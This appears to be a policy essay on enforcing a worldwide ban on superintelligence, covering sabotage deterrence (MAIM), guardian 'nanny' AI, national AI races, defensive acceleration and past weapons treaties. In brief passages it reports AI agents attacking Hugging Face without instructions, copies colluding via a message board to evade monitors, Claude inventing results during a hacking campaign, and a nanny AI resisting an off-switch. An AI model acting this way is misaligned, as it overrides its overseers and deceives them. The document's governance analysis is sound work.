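The ladder also has a gap where it matters most, because the Council acts only by consensus, even when it approves an inspection. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. A veto would look suspicious, but the accuser could then only act alone. The draft allows any member with credible evidence to take Protective Actions on its own judgement, and the Council reviews them afterwards.

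The enforcement process is also slow. The five days for an explanation and the 24 hours for access add up to six days, not counting the Council's deliberations, while a state with a million H100s in the earlier illustration needs only 12 days for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. Sanctions can take years to work, and sometimes they never do. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and went on building more under UN sanctions. Other governments would have time to escalate step by step against a slow violator, but a fast one would push them straight to the most severe measure.

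Scher and colleagues try to limit the force that governments use to enforce the treaty. A government that attacks must publicly explain its purpose and the conditions for stopping, and may not annex territory or try to change the other country's government. The other members promise not to retaliate or to treat the attack as aggression. Similar treaties usually leave the threat of force unspoken, but Scher and colleagues think that stating it openly will deter cheating and make the limits clearer. The promise not to retaliate is the hardest part to believe, because a government that has just broken the treaty has little reason to keep that promise after an airstrike.

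### When a declining state would rather fight now

War is destructive, so two rivals should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon explained in 1995 why such deals can still fail, and Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006. When power is shifting, the rising state can promise to be generous later, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

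Suppose two rivals are disputing something worth 100 points to each, and a war would cost each of them 15 points. The declining state would win a war today half the time, so fighting now is worth 50 − 15 = 35 points to it. If its rival builds a superintelligence, its chance of winning falls to 5 percent. The rival could then expect 95 − 15 = 80 points from a war and would reject any deal that gave it less, which leaves at most 20 points for the declining state. So the declining state does better by fighting now. In general, it fights when

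Δ > c₁ + c₂

where Δ is the coming fall in its chance of winning, and c₁ and c₂ are what the war costs the two sides as shares of the prize. Here the fall is 45 percentage points and the combined cost is 30.

A government can't be sure that its rival will succeed. If it puts the chance at q, the expected fall is 45q, and war is the better choice only if q is above 30/45, or 67 percent. A ban that everyone trusted might keep q at a few percent, which would remove the motive for war. If a rumour of a secret project pushed q to 70 percent, the motive would return, even if the rumour was false.

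War between nuclear powers would bring far greater losses. If each side lost everything at stake, their combined losses would be 200 percent of its value. No fall in the chance of winning can be that large, so the theory predicts peace. But a government that expected its rival to destroy it anyway might give less weight to the losses from war, and one that hoped to keep its attack small would expect to lose much less.

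Suppose sabotage has an even chance of stopping the rival's project and leaves the saboteur 5 points worse off, including the risk of retaliation. It then prevents an average loss of half of 45q, or 22.5q, which is more than 5 once q passes 22 percent. These numbers are invented, but attacks that do little harm to the attacker always become attractive at a lower level of suspicion than wars do. If a ban left each side thinking there was a 30 percent chance the other was cheating, it might prevent a war and still lead to sabotage.

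The motive would also weaken if the stronger state could make a promise it couldn't break. Oscar Delaney considers whether the United States could build such a promise into its AI in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, his review of the debate over sabotaging AI projects. The AI would be trained never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any successor without that rule. Scher and Thiergart think a few years of research could probably make today's systems refuse to violate international agreements, but that this might be extremely difficult with more capable ones. China would also have to believe the AI really had this rule. Delaney thinks Washington may be reluctant to bind itself so tightly.

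### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Some strategists expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects and want to use that threat to maintain stability. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a theory called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang. Each great power would expect its rivals to sabotage any AI project that threatened to dominate them, so none would attempt one. The attacks would start with covert interference in a training run and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and then to strikes on other targets.

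The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that under nuclear deterrence states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it becomes dangerous. MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who the saboteur was. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and see it as a stopgap for some years until governments can verify each other's behaviour.

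MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against the usual conditions for deterrence and finds that it falls short. Its author agrees that countries won't stand by while a rival builds a superintelligence, but doubts that threats of sabotage would stop the rival.

A country can't credibly threaten to sabotage an AI project it can't detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push countries into accepting inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat is supposed to bring about inspections, but a government would need inspections to know when to carry it out.

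Spying is easier when AI companies have weak security. Delaney therefore says that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want companies to reach the highest security level. This conflicts with preventing theft, because the weaknesses that let Chinese spies watch an American model may also let them copy it. A ban enforced by inspectors would avoid this conflict, but its chip register would give each side a list of the other's data centres that it could bomb.

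Hendrycks and Khoja say frontier AI is easy to sabotage today. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, and powerful states could block the supply chains for months or years. MIRI answers that developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to one from before the sabotage. Destroying hardware is slow because it belongs to different companies in different places, and the owners can switch it off when they notice an attack.

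The arithmetic favours the defender. If a run uses every chip equally well, its length is inversely proportional to the number of chips that survive. For the run of 10²⁷ operations on a million H100s at half speed, this gives:

| Share of chips destroyed | Time to finish a new run |
|---|---|
| None | 12 days |
| 11% | 13 days |
| 50% | 23 days |
| 90% | 4 months |
| 97% | 13 months |

MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have hit. An equally successful attack on these chips would delay the run by about a day and a half. To delay it by a year, the attacker would have to destroy nearly everything and stop the owner from buying replacements. In the war games that MIRI's author has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them, though he admits the sample is small.

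Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at AI systems that do all the work of designing their successors. MIRI thinks this is far too late, because the step from there to a decisive advantage could be very short. A government could also automate its research gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years for such a process. They add that vague threats can deter, since American generals have never said exactly how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threat.

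MIRI would move the line back to chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to see. This would fit a ban well, but the theory of preventive war suggests that a government has less reason to risk a war over a line that is easier to see, so a cheat may guess that the threat is a bluff. A new chip factory might raise a rival's estimate of q to only 10 percent, and at that level even sabotage would not be worthwhile in the example above.

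Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too early, and call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself. This is a reasonable moral position, but it won't calm a crisis in which both governments think they are defending themselves.

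Small attacks may also fail to deter, which makes larger ones tempting. MIRI distinguishes threatening to make a project fail from threatening to punish the country that runs it. If sabotage only delays the project, the saboteur has to threaten punishment, such as attacks on power grids or military bases, which are much more likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that protected its project and ignored every warning would prove its hostile intentions, and other states could then consider "sober next steps". They don't say what those steps are, but few peaceful options would remain.

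Another danger is that governments may not know who or what caused an incident. Hidden sabotage may spare the victim from having to respond in public, but it also means an ordinary fire or software failure could look like an attack. A government might also blame a rival for something an AI did without orders, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Other critics doubt that states would be frightened enough to try sabotage at all. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States and China are probably only months apart, so neither may gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

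In his own review, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. He treats the steps as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response. Even if he is too pessimistic, a policy with about a 25 percent chance of slowing a rival by six months is far from a guarantee.

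### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times, which gives some evidence of what force can do. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started working. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the raid unanimously, which suggests that the right to self-defence claimed in the draft treaty would be disputed. The attack removed one route to a bomb, but Saddam Hussein responded with a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, and by 1991 Iraq may have been only a few years from a weapon. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that programme. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid helped to create the determined effort it was meant to prevent.

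The inspections in Iraq also ended badly. After Iraq obstructed the inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in December 1998. The inspectors had left just before the bombing and did not return for nearly four years. By then American leaders were convinced that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons programmes. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no active nuclear programme. The bombing may have destroyed some equipment, but it also deprived outsiders of their best source of information.

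Israel had more success in Syria. In September 2007 it destroyed a secret reactor, which Syria never rebuilt. Israel said nothing about the raid for years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. The draft treaty would require an attacker to publish a statement about each Protective Action as soon as security permitted. This should help prevent governments from abusing the treaty, but the Syrian case suggests it could also make war more likely.

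The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from almost no time to about two years. Iran replaced the machines, and by the end of 2013 it had installed roughly twice as many centrifuges as before the attack. A 2015 agreement limited the programme more tightly than the worm had, until the United States left the agreement in 2018.

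In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and American aircraft joined in nine days later, partly to disable the deeply buried plant at Fordow. In an early assessment that was leaked to the press, American intelligence analysts estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after 12 days. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who lost track of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade.

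Outside Syria, the attacks mostly just delayed nuclear programmes, and inspectors sometimes lost access as a result. An AI programme might be easier to set back in one way, because a country under a chip embargo could not replace a destroyed data centre as quickly as Iran replaced its centrifuges. It would be harder to set back in another way, because someone could carry a finished model out of the building on a small drive, whereas Iran's uranium, which may have survived the bombing, is heavy, radioactive and dangerous to move.

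None of these targets had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before the first Chinese test in 1964 but decided against it, and China got the bomb. The historical record therefore supports threatening force against a small state that refuses to join a ban, but it offers very little support for the United States and China using force against each other.

### Enforcement that doesn't need an attack

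Scher and colleagues mention ways to build enforcement into the agreement, but leave them out of their main draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips. Every new chip could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, so a country that left the agreement would lose the use of its new chips. Governments could also put the largest data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them.

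The approval system is the most promising of these, because nobody has to decide to attack. Under the draft, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making machines, but it could refuse. If the chips needed fresh approval every month, refusing would gain it at most a month of computing. Trying to remove the lock would also warn the other countries. But this needs chips that even their owner can't tamper with, which may be years away. A switch that can turn off a country's AI is also a weapon, and China and the United States would each worry that the other might use it during a crisis over Taiwan.

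A country can also reduce its own reasons to attack. Frelinger and Mueller propose a "Rideout" strategy to make the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In the earlier example, suppose better defences left the declining state with a 30 percent chance of winning against a superintelligent rival instead of 5. That chance would then have fallen by 20 points, less than the 30 points the state would lose by going to war, so fighting would not be justified even if the rival were certain to break out. However, data centres built to survive an attack are also harder to shut down if their owner breaks the ban.

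Whether a threat deters a country from cheating also depends on what the country has to lose. Rehman and colleagues object to MAIM that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try to build the AI. Under a ban that permits ordinary AI, a country would have more to lose by cheating, because it could lose its chatbots, its medical software and its supply of new chips without any military attack. For that threat to work on the United States or China, the rest of the world would have to be able to cut that country off from chips, and both countries are trying to make sure that nobody can.

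## Using one AI, or many, to stop dangerous ones

Inspections, sanctions and airstrikes all depend on governments noticing a forbidden project and reacting in time. Some people would rather give that job to AI. The most ambitious plans aim to guarantee that once one powerful system exists, it or the people who control it will prevent anyone from building another. More modest plans assume that somebody will eventually build a dangerous AI, and rely on other AI systems or better defences to limit the damage.

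Daniel Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, explains why anyone would want something so drastic. In a fast takeoff, an AI improves itself to superintelligence too quickly for people to react. If every AI project carries some risk of this, humanity's chance of survival shrinks exponentially with the number of projects. At 2 percent per project, the chance of surviving 50 projects is about 36 percent. Halving the risk per project only doubles the number of projects it takes to reach the same chance of survival, so somebody eventually has to end the dangerous period.

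Dewey finds four kinds of strategy that might end the danger: international coordination, such as a ban; an AI that acts worldwide on its own authority; a project whose members use powerful AI to stop everyone else; and a decisive lead in some other technology. Each would have to keep working if governments took over or restricted AI projects, and deal with developers who can't or won't pay for safety. In slides from the previous year, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014), Dewey called planning and carrying out a complete solution "probably too hard" and preferred research that would leave later decision-makers better informed.

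A guardian AI replaces a long series of risks with one large one. In the earlier example of ten actors over twenty years, an agreement that held each actor to a 0.05 percent yearly chance of cheating successfully still had a 10 percent chance of failing. Building a guardian would be safer only if the whole venture had less than a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

### A nanny for humanity

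The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, suggested building a machine that would look after humanity for a while and then go away. It would be smarter than people, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than apes, but would not improve itself much further. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include:

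- a strong inhibition against changing its goals or quickly raising its own intelligence
- preventing any technology that would threaten its ability to do its job
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance
- staying open to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals
- helping to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity
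- handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel thinks nobody can stop technology from advancing, and that each advance lets people do more damage with less money and skill. He thinks governments are too slow to keep watch, so an AI "nanny" has to do it. He finds it conceivable that one party would install the nanny without asking anyone else, or that the most powerful governments would do it together.

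Goertzel's case depends on the claim that an AI nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that stays friendly while it redesigns itself. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making that superintelligence safe. Goertzel replies that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals intact through radical self-improvement, which a nanny would never attempt.

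This removes one problem, but the designers must still give the machine the right goals in the first place. Goertzel was thinking of AI designs in which programmers write the goals explicitly. He conceded that the job might be harder with a system its designers barely understood, such as a close copy of the human brain. Today's models are much more like that. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can adjust a model's parameters by hand to give it a particular goal. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had no instructions to do so, and an AI nanny would have far more power than those models.

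The nanny could also interpret its goals in dangerous ways. A device for switching it off would threaten its ability to do its job, so it might conclude that it had to prevent anyone from making one. It would also have to guess what a majority of people would think of actions they hadn't been told about. Goertzel relies on the nanny's openness to correction, but admits that it might misinterpret that goal too. He argues only that the project may be better than the alternatives, not that it is safe.

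Turchin and colleagues describe weaker nannies that people might control more easily. The simplest is a worldwide surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI, much like a treaty whose inspectors have better software. The next is a system whose ability comes from a huge store of data, followed by a network of narrow AIs acting as police. Turchin and colleagues hope for a middle level at which the nanny is capable enough to stop forbidden research but can still be controlled. They also suggest that the nanny's enormous size would keep it from leaking onto the internet, but this is no longer reassuring because the leading open models fit on a pocket-sized drive.

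### One decision-maker for the world

An AI nanny that worked would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that enough people followed and enforced on one another. A machine singleton might be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions, which could include a ban on building rivals.

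Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers may never solve among themselves. A ban on AI needs some of a singleton's power. Turchin and colleagues say that a UN agency strong enough to contain AI by force would amount to a world government built for that one purpose. Governments could still dissolve the agency, whereas nobody could overrule a singleton.

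When a state fails today, its people can emigrate, and its neighbours can overtake it, invade it or show it a better way to live. None of this would help against a bad singleton, because there would be no other states. Bostrom thought surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might keep one in power forever. He still thought it more likely than not that some singleton would eventually form.

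### Racing ahead in order to stop the others

In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in AI by securing its chip supply, building quickly and slowing its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then use its military superiority to back an offer to other countries of a share of the benefits in return for their support.

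Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine an American version called the US National Project. The government takes control of the country's leading AI developers, blocks foreign ones, and uses AI to speed up AI research. If this produces a decisive strategic advantage, the government uses that advantage to prevent dangerous projects elsewhere. For comparison, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years. The same share would be about $150 billion a year now.

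Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or rogue states get hold of dangerous AI.
3. The race leads to war or sabotage.
4. Progress stalls for lack of computing power or better methods.
5. The AI escapes human control.
6. The AI doesn't provide a decisive advantage, perhaps because it can't stop nuclear retaliation.
7. Someone uses it to seize power, or leaders refuse to use it because the measures needed are too invasive.

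If the project had a 90 percent chance of avoiding each failure, and the chances were independent, its chance of avoiding all seven would be only 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. For a 90 percent chance overall, it would need about 98.5 percent on each. Any of the failures would leave the world without a guarantee against harmful AI, though not all would be catastrophes. A project that stalled, for example, would only waste money.

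The leader also has to stay ahead. RAND describes one school of thought in which rivals invest and imitate until an early advantage wears away, and another in which the leader in AGI could entrench its position permanently. If the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate, every month the leader spends checking its system uses up one of those six. Some developers hope to avoid this problem by having early AGI systems do the safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt this will work, because early systems may not be good enough to solve the safety problem quickly, and better ones would be more dangerous if they were already pursuing goals of their own.

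Announcing such a plan would speed up the race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state is more willing to race when the winner takes more from the loser, and a winner that stops everyone else takes nearly everything. Barnett and Scher expect that an American project might draw China into an arms race or provoke it to threaten sabotage. Turchin and colleagues recall that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought building a doomsday bomb could be more provocative than a nuclear attack.

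According to Turchin and colleagues, Dewey distinguished two ways to use a lead in AI. A proactive AI prevents others from being built, by starting preemptive wars if necessary. A reactive AI leaves rival projects alone and only limits the harm if one of them takes off. The reactive AI would frighten rivals less, but it would have to win every time against systems it had allowed to grow.

Barnett and Scher rate the race and three other scenarios on four dangers. The ratings are their own judgements, and both work for MIRI, which favours a halt.

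| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

An early form of a leading coalition already exists. The Hudson Institute describes Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chain for AI chips, which Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined as its eighth and ninth signatories. A secure supply chain is only the first step in Amodei's plan, and he has since put more weight on restraint. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he called for governments to have the power to block or withdraw AI models that outside testers judge too dangerous.

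### A single joint project

If the prize for being first causes the race, the leading countries could try to share it. They would pool their chips and researchers in one laboratory, as European countries did for physics at CERN, and forbid advanced AI work anywhere else. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 similarly proposed to put nuclear research under international control. Turchin and colleagues think a shared AI laboratory could build a nanny.

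A joint laboratory would have less reason to hurry, and its members could watch one another. It would still have to make its AI safe, and stopping everyone else would still require the chip registers, inspections and penalties of a ban. Every member's staff would also know how the finished model worked, so a government that left with a copy could use it on its own almost immediately, whereas a government that cheated during a halt would first have to build the system.

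Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for ending their halt. Halting first makes sense because it would allow time to solve the safety problem and to decide who should control the resulting AI. Otherwise the project's directors would hold much the same power as a state that won the AI race, checked only by the governments that appointed them. Countries outside that group would have little reason to trust the project.

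The political prospects for a joint project are discouraging. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how the G7 brought AI executives to its summit in France and the UN convened all 193 of its members in Geneva. A joint project would need far more agreement than either meeting. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes something more achievable, a research partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that would pool their resources to build frontier models and protect their sovereignty. This might reduce their dependence on American and Chinese companies, but it would not stop either superpower from building a dangerous AI. By Dewey's reasoning, another frontier project would also add to the chance of disaster.

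### Many AIs that keep each other in check

Other people think it is safer to have many powerful AIs, none of which can dominate. Turchin and colleagues describe a network of AIs that is collectively more intelligent than any single rogue AI, so its members can detect and contain one that starts to grow out of control. The members would have different goals, which protects against a mistake in any one of them. Competing companies and governments would supply the AIs, so nobody would need to seize power to create the network. For this reason, the proposal best addresses the problem of unchecked power.

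The network works only if no member improves so fast that it leaves the rest behind, if cooperation benefits all of them, and if they have a peaceful way to settle disputes. Turchin and colleagues warn that it could collapse into a war between AIs or the dictatorship of one. A rogue AI might also do damage locally, for example by making a dangerous virus, before the others could react. In 2019, Turchin and colleagues still rated narrow AI services, combined into a kind of police, among the safest approaches. The police would need surveillance everywhere, and somebody would have to decide what they looked for.

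The monitors would also need to fail in different ways. Suppose three monitors each miss 10 percent of dangerous acts. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 percent of those acts get past all three. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, the full 10 percent may get past. Copies can also work together on things they shouldn't, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board in July 2026.

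### Building defences before the attacks come

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, which needs no police force. Governments and companies would speed up technologies that protect people, such as secure software, air filtering and early detection of diseases, so that dangerous AI does less harm when it arrives. The plan works where defence takes fewer resources than attack and reaches people before the attack does. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* sets out a similar agenda for the United States and its allies, in which governments use frontier AI to learn what enemies could do with it and to prepare countermeasures. It adds that governments need to test powerful open-weight models before release.

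Computer security is the best place to see how well AI can defend against dangerous AI. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. That is very good news for defenders who can't afford expert staff. But these repairs were made in a contest, and a repair protects people only after the owners of the affected computers install it.

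Three months later Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and broken into a few. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made a handful of decisions in each campaign. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented results, which slowed the attackers down. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face without anyone directing them.

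This evidence suggests that AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws, but that attackers can currently use what they find sooner. An attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to repair every copy of the software. However, these are only a few cases, and successful attacks make the news more often than attacks that a repair prevented. Defenders also have the advantage of being able to read their own source code, and a developer can give them a new model before anyone else.

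The value of that head start depends on how quickly people install repairs. Suppose a flaw affects 100,000 computers, and each month the owners of half the remaining vulnerable ones fix them. With a three-month head start, 12,500 computers are still vulnerable when the attackers get the same tool. With ten months, only about 100 are. The longer head start would prevent most of the harm, but it wouldn't be enough for a guarantee if one of those 100 computers controls something that could cause a catastrophe.

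Scher and colleagues make a similar point against all defence-first plans. Even if defenders could eventually secure every important computer, there would probably be a period when AI could attack systems that nobody had yet secured. They think biological weapons may be worse, because making a pathogen could stay much cheaper than protecting everyone from it. Barnett and Scher add that deterrence doesn't work on a terrorist who expects to die, so defences have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, including kinds that AI has yet to invent. To show how hard this is, dynomight imagines a country that splits its population into isolated groups of five million to stop AI-made plagues, and notes that the AI could design a disease that birds carry.

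Buterin answered a version of this argument in 2025, in a response to the AI Futures Project's story *AI 2027*. He objected that such stories give the attacker extraordinary new technology while everyone else's defences stay about as they are. If AI can design a terrible virus, other AIs can help to design vaccines, sensors and cleaner air in the same years. Some of these defences work without anyone knowing which virus is coming. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other. Suppose a new virus would normally spread from each person to three others. Filtered air that halves transmission, and masks that cut what remains by 40 percent, reduce this to

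3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

and the outbreak dies out. If the virus would normally spread to six others, the same defences leave 1.8, and it keeps growing.

This is a good reason to build the defences whatever else governments do. Even Barnett and Scher, who are pessimistic about the approach, think that monitoring orders for synthetic DNA could reduce some biological risks at small cost. But the defences may not be in place everywhere in time, and an attacker with a capable AI might choose a more contagious virus or release several at once. In January 2025 Buterin suggested that governments should also be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to gain time if dangerous AI arrived before the defences were ready. To do that, they would have to know where most of the world's AI chips were and be able to switch them off.

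## How well earlier weapons bans held

Nobody has tried any of these plans on AI. The best evidence on whether a worldwide ban can hold comes from the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which have been in force for 29 to 56 years. The treaties differ widely in their checks for cheating, and members have cheated on all of them.

### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons, while every other member promises never to acquire them. Those members may use nuclear power under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the nine nuclear-armed countries had 12,187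 warheads in January 2026.

Far more countries have considered building the bomb than have built it. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* counts 31 that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that started one and ten that acquired usable weapons. One of the ten, South Africa, secretly built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them, joined in 1991 and made this public two years later. According to NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection*, Brazil and Argentina abandoned their programmes before they accepted binding limits, so the treaty doesn't explain every country's decision to stop.

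The most useful cases for judging an AI guarantee are countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons and then broke the rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency's governing board has found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements.

| Member | What it hid | How others found out |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A large effort to enrich uranium | Inspectors went in after it lost the 1991 Gulf War |
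| Romania | A tiny plutonium experiment in 1985 | A new government reported it in 1992 |
| North Korea | How much plutonium it had separated | Inspectors' samples didn't match its account in 1992 |
| Iran | Enrichment work, for about 18 years | An exile group exposed a secret plant in 2002 |
| Libya | Centrifuges and a bomb design from the black market | American and British spies followed a shipment in 2003 |
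| Syria | A reactor | Israeli spies found it before Israel bombed it in 2007 |

Routine inspections exposed violations only in North Korea. In Iraq, inspectors regularly visited the sites that the government declared, while secret work went on in other buildings of the same complex. The International Atomic Energy Agency later asked members for wider access, which they can refuse.

Five of the six countries (83 percent) never got a bomb, and force helped to stop at least two of those five. That success rate is below the roughly 95 percent of attempts that detection and enforcement had to stop in the earlier illustration of ten actors over twenty years. Six cases are too few to give a precise rate, and any undetected cheat would lower it.

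Detecting cheating also didn't guarantee stopping it. North Korea tested a bomb 14 years after the inspectors found the discrepancy. NIPP (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, claims that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. North Korea fits this only partly, because American leaders also knew that its artillery could hit Seoul, and a 1994 deal did freeze its plutonium production for eight years.

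Discovering a hidden weapons programme can also be dangerous. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear — and why some do not*, the political scientist Vipin Narang calls South Africa the only country that hid its nuclear programme until it succeeded. He thinks hidden programmes are most likely to cause a crisis when great powers discover them and try to end them. A guarantee meant to prevent conflict over AI would face the same problem whenever its inspectors found a hidden project.

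### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It bans a whole class of weapon for everybody, so it is closer in form to a ban on superintelligence than the nuclear treaty is. But it has no inspectors. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and many officials thought such weapons had little military use.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that act as official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time the treaty took effect. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation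 in 1980 but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

This record counts against plans that rely on whistleblowers. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat deputy director who defected in 1992, put its staff at about 30,000. If that is right, the programme used some five million person-months of work between 1975 and Pasechnik's defection. Even if only 1,000 people knew enough to expose it, it produced one decisive informer in 168,000 person-months. At that rate, the 330-person project in the earlier illustration would have about a 0.2 percent chance of exposure each month, rather than 28 percent. A treaty could improve on the Soviet rate, since Soviet scientists could rarely travel and nobody offered them rewards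 or asylum in advance, but the improvement would probably have to be enormous.

Governments spent six years negotiating inspections for the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and business secrets.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with the strongest inspections of the three. It now has 193 members. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check both weapons sites and ordinary chemical plants, and they watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States finished destroying its weapons in July 2023, eleven years after its final deadline.

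Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships took away for destruction. International investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018, and the convention's members suspended its voting rights in 2021. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) estimated in 2025 that more than 100 suspected sites might remain. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. Six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denies it.

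The convention lets any member demand a short-notice challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse, but Scher points out that no country has ever used this power. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and if the inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, they help clear a guilty country.

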